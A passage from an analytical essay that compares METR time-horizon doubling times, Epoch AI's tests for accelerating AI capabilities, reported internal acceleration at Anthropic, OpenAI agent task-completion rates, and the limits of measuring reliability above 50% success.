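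Doubling times are shorter in more recent periods on both sets of tasks, so the change of tasks didn't create the acceleration, but it did make the acceleration look larger. New test software had a smaller effect. When METR ran the old tasks on both its old and new systems, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old system to 6 on the new one, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The doubling time between these two models would be 113 days on the old system and 102 on the new one.

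Errors in the human times could matter more. METR has timed people on very few of its longest tasks, and a colleague of the January note's author warned that a consistent error in the estimated times would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR assumes, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon should be 160 minutes. The doubling time since GPT-4o, whose horizon is 5 minutes on the new tasks, would then be 112 days instead of 93, which would remove only part of the acceleration.

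METR published the three doubling times in January 2026, so GPT-6 Astra is an out-of-sample test of them. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 to September 2026 gives horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is closest to the 49 hours predicted from the shortest window and nearly three times the 14 hours predicted from the longest. The comparison is rough, because the GPT-6 Astra figure is second-hand, was reported without a margin of error and is based on different tasks. Still, a return to the slow rate of 2019 to 2023 looks unlikely so far. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 also looks too low, as she had suspected by February.

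Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach a working month in about April 2027. Fits to longer periods still give slower growth. Poleg, who republishes METR's data on his website, lists doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, using models up to April 2026.

The meaning of a month-long horizon is less clear. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with such a horizon might need a manager's regular feedback to do a month's work, or it might need none. The measurements can't show which, because the tasks involve no exchanges with a person.

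### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. The mathematics and WeirdML indexes use item-response theory to put all the models on one scale. The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure as functions of t, the time since the first observation.

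| Curve | Form | Course of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | a + bt | Steady |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for others | A jump, a change of rate or both |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | Steady, or one change of rate |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly accelerating |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Accelerating by equal amounts |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Accelerating |
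| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Accelerating at a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite on a finite date |

The analysts took the logarithm of METR's horizon first, so the exponential curve on that measure would mean that the number of doublings per year grows exponentially.

They compared the curves with an expanding window, which is close to how a forecaster works. For the time horizon, they fitted every curve to the data up to January 2024 and predicted all the later points. They then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves each time, until the end of the series. The windows for the other measures started between June 2024 and January 2025. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, which found that four different curves fitted about equally well,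 did not include this kind of test.

The choice of data points can also bias such a test, since a period with many releases may look like one of fast progress. The analysts therefore repeated the test with four versions of the data. One contained only record-setting models, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day. One of these kept the latest record until a new one replaced it, and the other used a straight line between records. The analysts also left out single points or blocks of data to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

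Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On each individual measure, some smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the precise growth rate.

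The split describes what happened with the benefit of hindsight. Someone extending the ECI in June 2024 couldn't have drawn a line for reasoning models, because none had come out yet. The split also can't predict whether another such change is coming. The three measures aren't independent confirmations either, since they all use data from many of the same AI models.

Reasoning may also be only part of the cause. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers also began using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them. The dates fit all of these explanations.

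### A lasting rate or a one-off step

If reasoning models had brought only a one-off gain, ECI scores would have jumped and then grown at the old rate again. Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before that. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At the old rate, the best model would have scored about 158 by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 167, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the gain since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

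The faster rate has therefore lasted about two years, which a single jump in 2024 cannot explain. Several jumps in quick succession would look the same as a faster rate, but the difference matters to a forecaster only if the jumps stop.

The ECI and the time horizon agree quite well on this rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, growth of 14 to 16 points a year means the horizon doubles every 3.8 to 4.3 months, close to the 3.6 months in METR's latest update.

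WeirdML is the exception, with a single straight line fitting best and no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. If that is right, the acceleration elsewhere partly reflects what developers chose to train for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change of pace.

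The faster rate could also fade as the rapid growth of reinforcement learning slows. Developers can expand it much faster than their total computing power for training only while it takes up a small share of that total. If it already takes up a tenth, its share can grow at most tenfold. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

Some evidence points to another acceleration since late 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed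 most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

The size and shape of this acceleration depend on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the rate otherwise unchanged, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's gain was catching up with the leading models, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

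The public ECI doesn't show a second acceleration of that size. If the best score had grown 1.9 times as fast from October 2025, it would have reached about 177 by September 2026 instead of 167. But one company can speed up without the whole frontier doing so, and its best internal models don't appear in public scores. The acceleration of 2024 seems well established for the kinds of work these tests cover, but the one since late 2025 is still in doubt.

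### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. METR's November tests included some work that depends on judgement. When models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

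These results show lower ability, but not slower improvement. METR found similar exponential trends when it applied its method to other subjects, though the horizons varied enormously. METR's January note says that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived the screen badly. At a doubling time of seven months, horizons would take about three to four years to grow by that factor. Nobody has yet measured models' judgement over enough years to say whether it follows such a trend.

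Even on software tasks, automatic scoring overstates how well AI models perform. METR found that the models' performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of checking it with a program.

OpenAI has published data on how often its agents complete real tasks from its own researchers without human intervention. In October 2026, they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

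METR's formula converts these percentages into rough horizons. With each month's curve based on two points, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. This horizon is much shorter than the benchmark horizon but grows nearly as fast. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is shallower. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they require extending the curves to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

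Naam reached a similar figure from more detailed data. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons converted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because researchers at OpenAI and Google know their own work well, unlike the people METR times.

A fixed 33-fold gap would only delay the trend by five doublings, or about 18 months at the latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. But four months allows for only about one doubling, which is far too little to establish a separate growth rate. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

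### Reliability above 50%

A model that fails half the time is of limited use when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. According to METR, some tasks aren't worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on the original task set. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest, so a user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

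METR's formula gives a horizon for any success rate, but the data can't support the horizons at high rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, a β of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require around 300 very different tasks for each band of task lengths, more than the 228 in its whole set. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were impossible because of a fault, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

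METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. If a model improves only at tasks it used to fail most of the time, the fitted curve can become shallower and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no less reliable on easier tasks.
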